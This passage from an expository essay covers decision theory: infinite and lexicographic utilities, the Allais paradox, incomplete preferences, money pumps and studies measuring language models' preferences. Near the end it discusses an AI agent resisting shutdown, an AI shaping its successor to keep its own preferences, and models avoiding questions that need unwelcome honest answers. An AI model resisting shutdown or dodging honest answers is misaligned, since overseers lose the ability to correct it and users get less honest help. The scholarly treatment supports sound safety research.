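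If an injury is worth minus infinity, the robot would likewise be indifferent between a one-in-a-billion chance of injury and a one-in-two chance, because both have the same expected utility. In a warehouse where every action carries some slight risk, it would be indifferent between all actions. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed breaking such ties by choosing whatever makes the infinite prize most likely. That gives sensible answers, but Hájek points out that Pascal's argument contains no such principle. For the robot, the extra principle would be to minimise H, which the program already did without infinite utilities.

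Hájek also tries a large finite value for salvation, which works much like the weight of 1025. Suppose that, of everyone who will ever live and who gives God's existence a positive probability, the most sceptical puts it at one in a million. Suppose also that believing lowers utility by one unit. If salvation is worth two million units, believing has the higher expected utility for everyone in the group. But someone outside the group who put the probability at one in ten million would expect only 0.2 units from salvation, less than the one unit lost by believing, and would decline.

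Endless time can create an infinite priority without any infinite numbers. In another of Hájek's versions, salvation brings one unit of utility per unit of time forever, and we judge each life by its long-run average. Earthly pleasures last a finite time, so they add nothing to this average. Salvation has an average of 1, so any chance of it outweighs all earthly pleasures. An agent that cares only about the average obeys the axioms, because it is indifferent to earthly pleasures. If it uses them to break ties between equal averages, it violates continuity, as the robot does.

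### Utilities with more than one level

The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent can do without continuity and still maximise an expected utility of sorts. If its preferences meet the other three axioms, we can give each outcome an ordered list of numbers instead of a single one. To evaluate a gamble, we average each position in the list separately. We then compare two gambles by the first position in which they differ. For the robot, the averages are (−H, R):

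| Option | List | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| No risk, reward 0.3 | (0, 0.3) | best |
| No risk, reward 0 | (0, 0) | middle |
| Risk of 2⁻¹¹, reward 1 | (−2⁻¹¹, 1) | worst |

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list must be. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers are enough if there is one infinitely bad outcome and preferences among safe gambles satisfy continuity. We could also replace (−H, R) with (−H, R − 5H) without changing any choice, because the second number matters only when the options have the same H. So for this agent, an injury has no definite worth in units of reward.

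Lists of real numbers can also represent Debreu's ordering. *The Foundations of Utility* (Chipman, 1960) shows that such lists can represent any transitive ordering of any set of alternatives. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) extends the approach to gambles when preferences are neither continuous nor complete.

Another option is to keep a single utility but let it take hyperreal or surreal values. Both number systems add infinitely large and infinitely small quantities to the real numbers. John Conway, who invented the surreal numbers, builds them in stages, placing each new number between two sets of earlier ones. The number ω has all the whole numbers on its left and nothing on its right, so it is greater than every whole number. Unlike ∞, it follows the usual rules of arithmetic, so ω/2 is smaller than ω,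 and ω + 1 is larger.

If an injury lowers utility by ω, the robot maximises R − ωH. A risk of 2⁻¹¹ lowers utility by ω/2048, which is still more than any finite reward, and a risk of 2⁻¹⁰ lowers it by twice as much. The robot therefore makes the same choices as the original program at every level of precision. The computer doesn't need to store anything infinite, because it can compare two such values by comparing H first and then, if H is equal, R.

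*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) proves a representation theorem for surreal utilities and shows that its theory respects dominance reasoning even when values are infinite. In Pascal's wager, where p is the probability that God exists and ω is the infinite reward for believing, the theory ranks believing above tossing a coin or rolling a die to decide whether to believe, because p × ω is more than half of p × ω. But the theory doesn't vindicate Pascal. If two rival gods each reward only their own followers with ω, someone who gives the first a probability of 2 per cent and the second 1 per cent should follow the first, and someone with the opposite probabilities should follow the second.

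Hájek stresses that lists and surreal numbers are not equivalent. Suppose the probability of an injury were infinitely small, say 1/(2ω). With surreal utilities, the risk would lower expected utility by ω × 1/(2ω) = 0.5, so the robot would accept it for a reward of 1. With lists, the robot would refuse, because any increase in H, even an infinitely small one, outranks any reward. A robot given only ordinary fractions as probabilities will never face this choice. Surreal utilities also fit poorly with Pascal's view that adding one to infinity doesn't increase it.

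### Which goals a reward can express

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which says we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If this were true, it would cover the robot's goal. Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between gambles on finite histories.

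If the preferences obey the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, some reward always fits them, because we can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, the preferences must obey a fifth axiom. It requires that adding the same step to the front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step:

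u(step followed by history) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(history)

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ fit them in this way.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) describes one type of goal that breaks the fifth axiom. An agent walks through two rooms, each with a left key and a right key, and must press a different key in each. If it pressed left in the first room, pressing right in the second must earn more reward than pressing left, and the reverse must hold if it pressed right. A reward that depends only on the second press can't meet both conditions. If the second room contains a reminder of the first press, the reward can depend on that too and meet both, so this goal breaks the axiom only under a particular description of what the agent observes.

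The warehouse robot's preferences violate continuity, so no single reward matches them for every gamble, even if the reward depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues note that lists of rewards can express more goals than single rewards can, but only by violating at least one axiom.

Engineers who want a safe robot have other options. Shakerinava and colleagues compare them using the example of a path that can cut through a dangerous area. The table gives made-up numbers for such a choice.

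| Route | Risk | Reward | Reward − 100 × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long way round | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Along the edge | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Straight through | 0.02 | 1 | −1 |

With a penalty of 100 per injury, the robot goes along the edge. If it has to maximise reward while keeping the risk below 5 per cent, it goes straight through, since it gains nothing from being safer than the limit. Goals with such a limit can violate independence as well as continuity. A robot that puts safety first takes the long way round, and so does one with a limit of zero. But if the long way had a risk of 0.0001, a limit of zero would rule out every route, while the safety-first robot would still take the long way.

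Giving up continuity complicates planning less than one might expect. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in an environment with finitely many states, a lexicographic agent has a policy that is best from every starting state and always takes the same action in a given state. Agents with a limit on risk, by contrast, may need to randomise. The theorem assumes that later events count for less at every level of priority, including safety. This doesn't quite fit the robot, which minimises the chance that an injury ever happens. A robot that discounted injuries by 1 per cent a day would prefer a certain injury in 100 days to a 40 per cent chance of one today, because it would treat the later injury like a 37 per cent chance of one today. The theorem may well extend to the undiscounted case, but the paper doesn't show this.

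*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents algorithms that learn to pursue such goals. Given a ranked list of rewards, they maximise the first, then maximise the second among the policies that are best on the first, and so on. The paper proves that the algorithms converge, and motivates them with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which rank not harming people above obeying orders.

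Shakerinava and colleagues concede that strict priorities suit only goals that can't be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon. Strict priorities work even less well when the robot learns the risks from experience, because its estimates are almost never exactly equal. A difference of one in a billion, which may be pure noise, would then decide the robot's action, and the reward would hardly ever matter. An earlier algorithm by Kyle Wray and colleagues allows some slack at each level of priority. Suppose the robot ignores differences in risk of up to 1 percentage point and has three actions, A, B and C, with risks of 0, 0.8 and 1.6 per cent and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Offered two at a time, it prefers B to A and C to B, because the rewards are higher and the differences in risk are small enough to ignore. But it prefers A to C, because that difference in risk is too large to ignore,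 so its preferences form a cycle.

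## Finite agents that break the axioms

If the odds are coarse enough, a finite penalty could reproduce all of the warehouse robot's choices. Ordinary people, however, break the axioms in a way that can be detected even with coarse odds. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published an example that needs only four gambles, with odds in whole percentages. A common version uses dollars and can be pictured as a draw from 100 tickets.

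| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

People choose first between A and B, then between C and D. They usually see only the odds, so B appears as a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many people choose A, because it is certain, and then D, because 10 per cent is nearly as good as 11 per cent and the prize is much larger.

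No utility function for money fits this pair of choices. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, one million and five million. Choosing A over B means that

u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.89 × u(1) + 0.01 × u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

Choosing D over C means that

0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0)

and subtracting 0.89 × u(0) leaves

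0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1)

which is the opposite. Even extreme caution about money can't explain the pattern, because the contradiction doesn't depend on the three utilities.

Choosing A and D violates the independence axiom. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so under this axiom they shouldn't affect either choice. Without those tickets, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. Savage, whose theorem relies on a similar axiom, chose A and D when he first saw the problem, but after laying out the payoffs by ticket he decided that he had made a mistake.

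A very short program can make the same choices. It takes any certain prize of at least $900,000, and otherwise takes the gamble with the highest average winnings. The program is finite and computable, but if the outcomes are amounts of money, it isn't a utility maximiser in the axiomatic sense.

### How often people choose this way

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made questions like these famous in 1979. When 4,098 people in 19 countries later answered 17 of their questions, 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions replicated. Within individual countries, 89 per cent of the comparisons replicated, and the one closest to Allais's replicated in all 19. However, most of the effects were smaller than in 1979, and the prizes were imaginary.

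How often people violate expected utility depends heavily on the size of the prizes. In a representative sample of 1,426 Dutch people, about half violated it when the questions offered imaginary millions. Only about a fifth did when the top prize was an imaginary 25 euros, and about a quarter when it was a real 25 euros. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people become more consistent when a lot of real money is at stake. The participants were 955 students in Nairobi, and the largest real prize was about $400, or roughly five months' income for the median participant.

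| Top prize | Chose A over B | Chose C over D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $4, imaginary | 28% | 11% | 17 points |
| About $4, real | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| About $400, imaginary | 48% | 17% | 31 points |
| About $400, real | 56% | 32% | 24 points |

The students who played for real money made only one choice each, so none of them could be caught violating independence. But they were randomly assigned to their choices, so if everyone obeyed independence, A should have been as popular as C. The 24-point gap suggests that at least about a quarter of the students would have chosen A and D if given both choices.

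Careless mistakes are unlikely to explain this pattern. An expected utility maximiser prefers A to B by the same amount as C to D, so mistakes that are more likely when two options are close in expected utility should affect both choices equally. But the pattern is far from universal. Gneezy and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 81 earlier experiments that found the result "fragile", because its frequency depends on how the experimenters present the gambles and on the prizes they offer.

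### A committee of two

Incomplete preferences are another way for a finite agent to break the axioms. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a committee that changes what it has only if every member agrees. In a later version, the members are David and John, who share a pizza and give the toppings these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
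| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The next table shows how they respond to offers to swap one pizza for another.

| Swap | Change for David | Change for John | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom for pepperoni | +1 | +1 | accept |
| Pepperoni for mushroom | −1 | −1 | refuse |
| Mushroom for anchovy | +2 | −1 | refuse |
| Anchovy for mushroom | −2 | +1 | refuse |
| Anchovy for pepperoni | −1 | +2 | refuse |
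| Pepperoni for anchovy | +1 | −2 | refuse |

The committee prefers pepperoni to mushroom, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. This isn't indifference, because an indifferent agent would switch for a small bonus. John still refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy even if the dealer adds a penny to the anchovy pizza.

One utility function can't describe these preferences. If refusing to swap in either direction meant that two toppings had equal utility, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni. Mushroom would then equal pepperoni, but the committee prefers pepperoni. Two utility functions describe the preferences exactly, because the committee accepts a swap when both members gain.

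In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed that when an agent's preferences are incomplete but meet suitable versions of the other axioms, some utility function still agrees with every preference the agent has. Adding David's and John's utilities gives such a function for the committee, with 3 for mushroom, 4 for anchovy and 5 for pepperoni. It correctly ranks pepperoni above mushroom, but it also ranks anchovy above mushroom, although the committee refuses that swap. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent such preferences without adding ones the agent lacks. The agent then likes one gamble at least as much as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

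Wentworth explains that a committee of this kind can represent any cycle-free preferences over a finite list of options. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members. The members are only a way of writing down the preferences, so they don't have to be people or separate parts of a machine.

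Under the veto rule, if the committee has no pizza yet and must order either mushroom or anchovy, its preferences don't determine which it will order. Something else has to settle it, such as a coin toss or who speaks first.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

A defender of the utility model can reply that the lists of outcomes were too short. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million feels worse than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. Suppose nothing has utility 0, one million has 1 and five million has 2, but nothing has utility −10 for someone who could have had a million for certain. Then

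EU(A) = 1

EU(B) = 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.99

EU(C) = 0.11 × 1 = 0.11

EU(D) = 0.10 × 2 = 0.20

so A and D are the best choices. The committee also gets a single utility function if each outcome includes the pizza it had before. We can give 1 to every swap that both members want, −1 to every other swap and 0 to keeping the same pizza.

The regret explanation is reasonable and testable. With the same numbers, someone choosing between a certain million and a 95 per cent chance of five million should take the gamble, because it is worth 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4. If people refuse, the numbers are wrong, and enough answers to such questions could show that no fixed amount of regret explains people's choices.

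If nothing limits what an outcome may include, each outcome can record every option the person could have chosen. The choice between A and B then shares no outcomes with the choice between C and D, so the independence axiom can't connect them. Any combination of choices is consistent, including A with D and B with C. A utility function over such outcomes can fit every possible set of answers, like Dewey's function for the thermostat, so it can't predict which answers the person will give.

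Adding the past to the outcomes may not make preferences complete. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Splitting "New York" into two outcomes, one for each route, removes the apparent contradiction. But nobody can swap having come from Washington for having come from Philadelphia, so we can't learn from this person's choices which of the two outcomes they prefer. We could give the two outcomes any utilities that fit the choices against Boston.

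Financial markets have the same structure on a much larger scale. Two markets may have the same prices but different distributions of wealth among their traders, and so may respond differently to the same offer. An observer could count the distribution of wealth as part of the outcome, but the traders would never all agree to change it just because an outsider preferred another distribution.

### Trades that end in a certain loss

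The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and later Yudkowsky, argued that capable AI systems will come to obey the axioms even if people don't. An agent that breaks them may accept a series of trades, called a money pump, that leaves it worse off whatever happens. Designers and competitors have reasons to remove this weakness, so on this argument the most capable systems should end up acting like expected utility maximisers.

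The short program that chooses A and D is easy to exploit. Suppose it holds option C, which pays a million if one of the first 11 tickets is drawn.

1. A dealer offers to replace C with D for $1. D has higher average winnings, so the program pays.
2. The dealer draws a ticket and says only whether it is one of the first 11. If it isn't, the program wins nothing, as it would have with C, and has lost $1.
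3. If it is, D now gives a 10 in 11 chance of five million. The dealer offers a certain million instead for another $1, and the program accepts because the prize is certain. It now has the million that C would have paid, minus $2.

The program is poorer in either case than if it had kept C and ignored the dealer.

A program that foresaw that the second trade would undo the first wouldn't pay for D. It would keep C, even though it prefers D. It could pay the dealer to withdraw the second offer, but declining that offer would cost nothing. Lin, who paid to avoid learning the result of her St Petersburg ticket, was in a similar position. A program that could commit in advance to declining the second offer would buy D, keep it and avoid the loss.

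In a 2022 book on such arguments, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson constructs money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, including some that work on agents who look ahead. Nobody has found one for continuity. The robot that puts safety infinitely above reward will pay a penny to remove any risk of injury, however small, but it gets some safety in return.

Adam Bales, another philosopher, takes this gap as a first reason to reject the argument. He also doubts that capable systems will avoid every money pump. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

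| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because nobody exploits these cycles very often or because voting has other advantages.

Bales adds that a money pump harms an agent only if somebody uses it, which takes a dealer who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods the agent would trade for. Obeying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from threats, lies or people who know the market better. Its designers might do more good by teaching it about finance than by making it consistent.

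An AI system that designs its own successor may have a further reason to keep its preferences unchanged. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these. That successor might pay to exchange C for A, which the original system regards as a loss.

These points show that the pressure towards consistency has limits, but it may be stronger for software than they suggest. A dealer has few chances to test trades on a board that meets a few times a year behind closed doors, but with a copy of a program, the dealer can try out millions of trades in private and then use the ones that work. Bales does expect exploitation to push AI systems towards the axioms, especially in situations they often face where losses are a serious risk. As with the thermostat, he adds, the model predicts nothing until one knows something about the system's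 goals.

### Whether incomplete preferences are a weakness

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) raises a more basic objection. AI safety writers often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a plan that is worse than another available one. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example, doesn't mention bad plans. Another of the cited theorems does, but it assumes completeness.

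In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one commenter argued that the same reasoning would show that there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since Kenneth Arrow's theorem also rests on assumptions that one can reject. Thornley answered that he was using earlier writers' definition of "coherence theorem". Whatever we call the theorems, applying them to a machine still requires an argument that its preferences will be complete.

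Money pumps might supply that argument. Imagine an agent with the pizza committee's preferences that accepts any swap unless it prefers what it already has. It swaps pepperoni for anchovy, then anchovy for mushroom, and ends up with a pizza it likes less than pepperoni. The committee itself avoids this because John vetoes the first swap and David the second.

Thornley's defence for an agent without vetoes is never to take an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up pepperoni may take anchovy but not mushroom. The rule never leaves the agent stuck with something worse than an option it gave up, because it can always keep what it has. The rule also never makes the agent refuse an improvement. If a new option were better than its current one but worse than one it had given up, its current option would also be worse than the one it gave up, and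 the rule would already have prevented that.

Gustafsson's argument rules out this use of memory because it assumes that a rational choice depends only on what is still available. That may be a sensible standard for people, but an engineer who wants to know whether a machine will lose money doesn't have to accept it, since the machine can avoid the loss just by remembering what it has turned down.

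*Let's look for coherence theorems* considers a more precise form of the claim, that anyone who doesn't maximise utility could switch to a strictly better strategy, and proves it false in general. For example, suppose David and John must choose one of three plans, worth 3 to David and 0 to John, 0 to David and 3 to John, or 1 to each. Neither of the first two plans is better than the third for both people. But no weighted average of their utilities favours the third plan, because it always scores 1 and one of the others always scores at least 1.5. If they can toss a coin to choose between the first two plans, each expects 1.5, which is better for both than the third plan.

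### A contract between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind about incomplete preferences, after another researcher pointed out that the members of a committee can make contracts. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) propose a contract in which John stops vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David stops vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The committee's preferences are then complete, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

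To see why both might sign, suppose the committee is equally likely to hold mushroom and receive one offer of anchovy, or to hold anchovy and receive one offer of pepperoni. If both members keep their vetoes, the committee ends up with mushroom or anchovy, worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. Under the contract, it ends up with anchovy or pepperoni, worth an average of 2.5 to David and 2 to John.

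The contract needs an adjustment if the second situation is three times as likely as the first. David expects 2.5 if both keep their vetoes but only 2.25 under the contract, because he gives up anchovy too often. They can fix this by drawing lots when they sign, so that David has only a one-third chance of losing his veto. The overall chance of anchovy is then three quarters, the same as without a contract, and the remaining quarter goes to pepperoni instead of mushroom. David now expects 2.75 instead of 2.5, and John 1.5 instead of 1.25.

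Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar lottery works whenever an agent prefers one option to another but can't compare either with a third. An agent with such preferences therefore has a reason to complete them, and an agent that can't improve itself in this way is already a utility maximiser. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, someone could earn money by arranging such contracts in real markets.

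Their contract is better for both members on average, before they know what offers will come, but not in every case. If the committee turns out to hold anchovy and David has lost his veto, he gets pepperoni, which he likes less. So the original committee can't be money-pumped, since no series of offers can make both members worse off, but it may miss gains it could have planned for. Whether this is a weakness depends on whether the agent can make binding plans and how well it can predict the offers.

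Wentworth and Lorell call their argument intuitive rather than fully rigorous, and list several gaps. Members with different beliefs about future offers may not agree on the odds, though bets or insurance could perhaps bridge the difference. Bargaining can also break down. In the simplest version, the members think about the future when they sign the contract but ignore it when they trade. That is odd for people, but it makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the terms and the agent only trades.

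The dispute matters to Thornley because he wants to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems safe to switch off. An agent that prefers a longer run to a shorter one may resist shutdown, and one with the opposite preference may seek it. A small bonus on either side would break exact indifference, but a missing preference survives small bonuses, as with John and the penny. In 2025, Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. He proves that such an agent, if it also meets some other conditions, maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. If agents tend to complete their preferences, as Wentworth and Lorell expect, that safeguard could disappear.

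### The cost of maximising

Besides the right preferences, obeying the axioms can require an impossible amount of computation, even if the utility function is trivial to compute.

Suppose a host plans a dinner with 100 courses and must choose fish or meat for each. Each guest makes one request about each of two courses, and is content if the host meets at least one of them. One guest from a long list will come, but the host doesn't know which, and wants to maximise the chance that the guest is content. A computer can quickly count the guests who would be content with a given menu. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) possible menus. Nobody knows a method for finding the best one that stays fast as the number of courses grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

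The problem becomes easy if a guest's utility is the number of requests that the host meets, because the host can then decide each course separately by counting which dish more guests asked for. The economist Modibo Camara studied agents whose choices obey the expected utility axioms and who must choose in a reasonable time, meaning one that doesn't explode as the number of decisions grows. He proved that, given a widely believed conjecture about which problems are hard, their utility functions must come close to splitting into separate parts, one for each decision, as the guest's utility does here. If the utility function treats all the decisions alike, it must split completely.

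A host who adopts such a utility function to be consistent may do badly. Suppose there are two courses and 100 possible guests, of whom 51 want fish for both and 49 want meat for both. If the host decides each course separately, both will be fish, and 49 guests will get nothing they asked for. Serving one course of each would make all 100 content.

With two courses, the host can check all four menus. With 100, the host has to rely on rough methods, but these can still do well. For example, tossing a coin for each course meets at least one of a guest's two requests three times out of four. Camara also shows that an agent with limited computing power can sometimes achieve more of what it wants by choosing in ways that no expected utility maximiser would. A designer may therefore have to choose between an agent that obeys the axioms and one that gets better results.

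## Language models tested for utility maximisation

A language model has a fixed number of weights and can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. From the context it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the computer running it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. There are finitely many contexts, so a program can reproduce all these probabilities, and given the same random numbers it can also reproduce the exact output. A model that saves notes and reads them later has memory beyond its context, but it is still computable.

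The exceptions for infinite and uncomputable agents therefore don't apply to language models. If we count the random numbers as part of the model, Dewey's construction makes it a utility maximiser in the behavioural sense. Whether it is one in the axiomatic sense is an empirical question, and researchers have to infer its preferences from answers that can vary between attempts.

### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

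Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and many sizes of Llama and Qwen. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

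There are 124,750 pairs of outcomes, so they asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs whose utilities seemed close. They then fitted a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies around an average each time the model answers. If outcome x has average μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1/2, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. If the averages are 2 and 0, the figure is 98 per cent.

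The fitted utilities predicted choices the researchers had held back, and did so more accurately for models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. Those models also had fewer cycles in their preferences. The largest models had cycles in less than 1 per cent of triplets of outcomes, compared with a quarter for an agent that tosses a coin for each choice.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested gambles, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 50 per cent chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each gamble as if it were one more outcome, then compared that utility with the expected utility of the gamble's prizes. The average difference was smaller for more capable models. They found the same trend when the models had to work out the odds themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the average utility of the possible Democratic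 winners, weighted by their chances.

This comparison is informative because the fitting method does not guarantee that a model's choices between gambles will match expected utility. In the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the gaps between utilities come from choices between gambles, but here they come from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another. Suppose all variances are 1/2, and a model chooses x over y 84 per cent of the time and y over z equally often. The fit then puts y halfway between x and z, so a model that maximises expected utility would be indifferent between y and a coin toss between x and z.

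Yet a small average difference doesn't show that a model obeys the independence axiom. In Allais's example, suppose nothing, one million and five million have utilities 0, 1 and 1.11. The expected utilities of A, B, C and D are then 1, 1.001, 0.11 and 0.111. An agent that values A, the certain million, at 1 but values each gamble at 0.01 below its expected utility will choose A over B and D over C, which violates independence. Testing each axiom directly is a better check, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) does this for all four.

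Unlike Dewey's function, the fitted utilities can be tested, because they could have failed to predict the choices left out of the fitting. They show that a model ranks outcomes consistently when asked. But a model that only reported which outcome most people would call better would also be consistent, even if its ranking had no effect on what it did elsewhere.

### Order, wording and indifference

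When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as choosing each outcome half the time. They argue that such answers express indifference when the model has to pick something, and point out that averaging makes the fitted utilities predict much better.

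The better predictions don't settle the matter, because averaging over the two orders would cancel a habit of favouring one position, whatever its cause. Adding a small bonus to one outcome, like the penny added to the anchovy pizza, would test this more directly. If the model still answers "A" in both orders when one outcome comes with an extra $10, it either is following a habit or, like the pizza committee, lacks a preference.

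The format also makes completeness hard to test. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an indifferent agent can have complete preferences too. And because the model may answer only "A" or "B", there is no answer for options it can't compare.

Some later experiments let models avoid choosing between the options. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) gave models the option "Prefer not to answer" in tests of social bias. The models used it, but it rarely changed their preferences by more than 5 percentage points. This suggests that forced choices don't create the preferences, at least in that setting. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to moral dilemmas. It excludes these answers when it ranks the models' values, and separately reports how common they are. Reporting them is sensible because a ranking built only from decisive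 answers can look more complete than the preferences behind it.

Superficial changes of wording seem to have little effect on the measured utilities. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and rephrased the request, and each model's utilities (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) remained highly correlated across these versions.

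Describing the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain can also change what an agent chooses. Suppose someone receives $100 and must then either give back $50 or toss a coin to decide whether to give back everything or nothing. The final amounts are the same as in a choice between $50 for certain and a coin toss for $100, so an agent that maximises expected utility over final amounts chooses the same way in both cases. People tend to take more risks when the choice is described as a loss. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that language models often do the same, including the reasoning models of the time, and that the effect depends on the language of the scenario.

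Risk aversion alone doesn't violate expected utility, because someone may value each extra dollar less than the one before. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all the models they tested were risk-averse in economic settings, though to very different degrees. The harder test is whether one utility function fits a model's choices across different tasks. Judging by its title, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports this kind of consistency for only some models. It also tested 100 people. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) asks models to bid for the St Petersburg gamble. A model could bid modestly by copying what people usually say, so the study also changes the game and checks whether the bids change coherently.

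Another test uses prices. If a model values swapping hotel A for hotel B at $20, and B for C at $30, it should value swapping A for C at $50. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility function in dollars can reproduce models' average numerical judgements, and finds that it cannot. The models were judging on behalf of a person whose tastes the prompt described, so the result is more about their reliability as advisers than about their own preferences.

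### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model's answers to a questionnaire have no consequences for it. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) tried to get closer to behaviour by comparing the principles models state with their choices in concrete scenarios. For instance, it asked a model whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then told the model that it controlled a runaway trolley. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the concrete scenario is still hypothetical. In their own experiments, the model has to carry out the task it chooses.

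The researchers tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. One experiment let the models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Another offered two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. The third offered two pieces of professional work from GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations. The researchers stopped the professional work after 300 tokens to save money, but the models had not been told this when they chose.

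The models had strong preferences, many of them shared. At the same length of output, they were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of a task if the task was tedious than if it was creative, and the difference was greater for more capable models. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and would choose such a question over an otherwise equally attractive one only about one time in seven. Nearly every model preferred questions that invited the kind of text models write when they are free to write anything.

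Cycles in the choices between questions were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. The correlation weakened to −0.60 when Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured options in one position. For the professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Wang and colleagues prefer to include all the models because they regard a cycle as incoherent even if a position habit causes it. Mazeika and colleagues would average out the habit and treat it as indifference, so the two groups could reach different conclusions from the same answers.

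But Wang and colleagues cite a study by Yamin and colleagues, also from 2026, that found models' revealed preferences to be only moderately coherent. The task choices that Wang and colleagues used also don't involve gambles, so they can reveal cycles but can't show whether a model's preferences satisfy independence or continuity.

### Working for a preferred outcome

One might expect a model to work harder for outcomes it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first fitted utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The outcomes were policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting.

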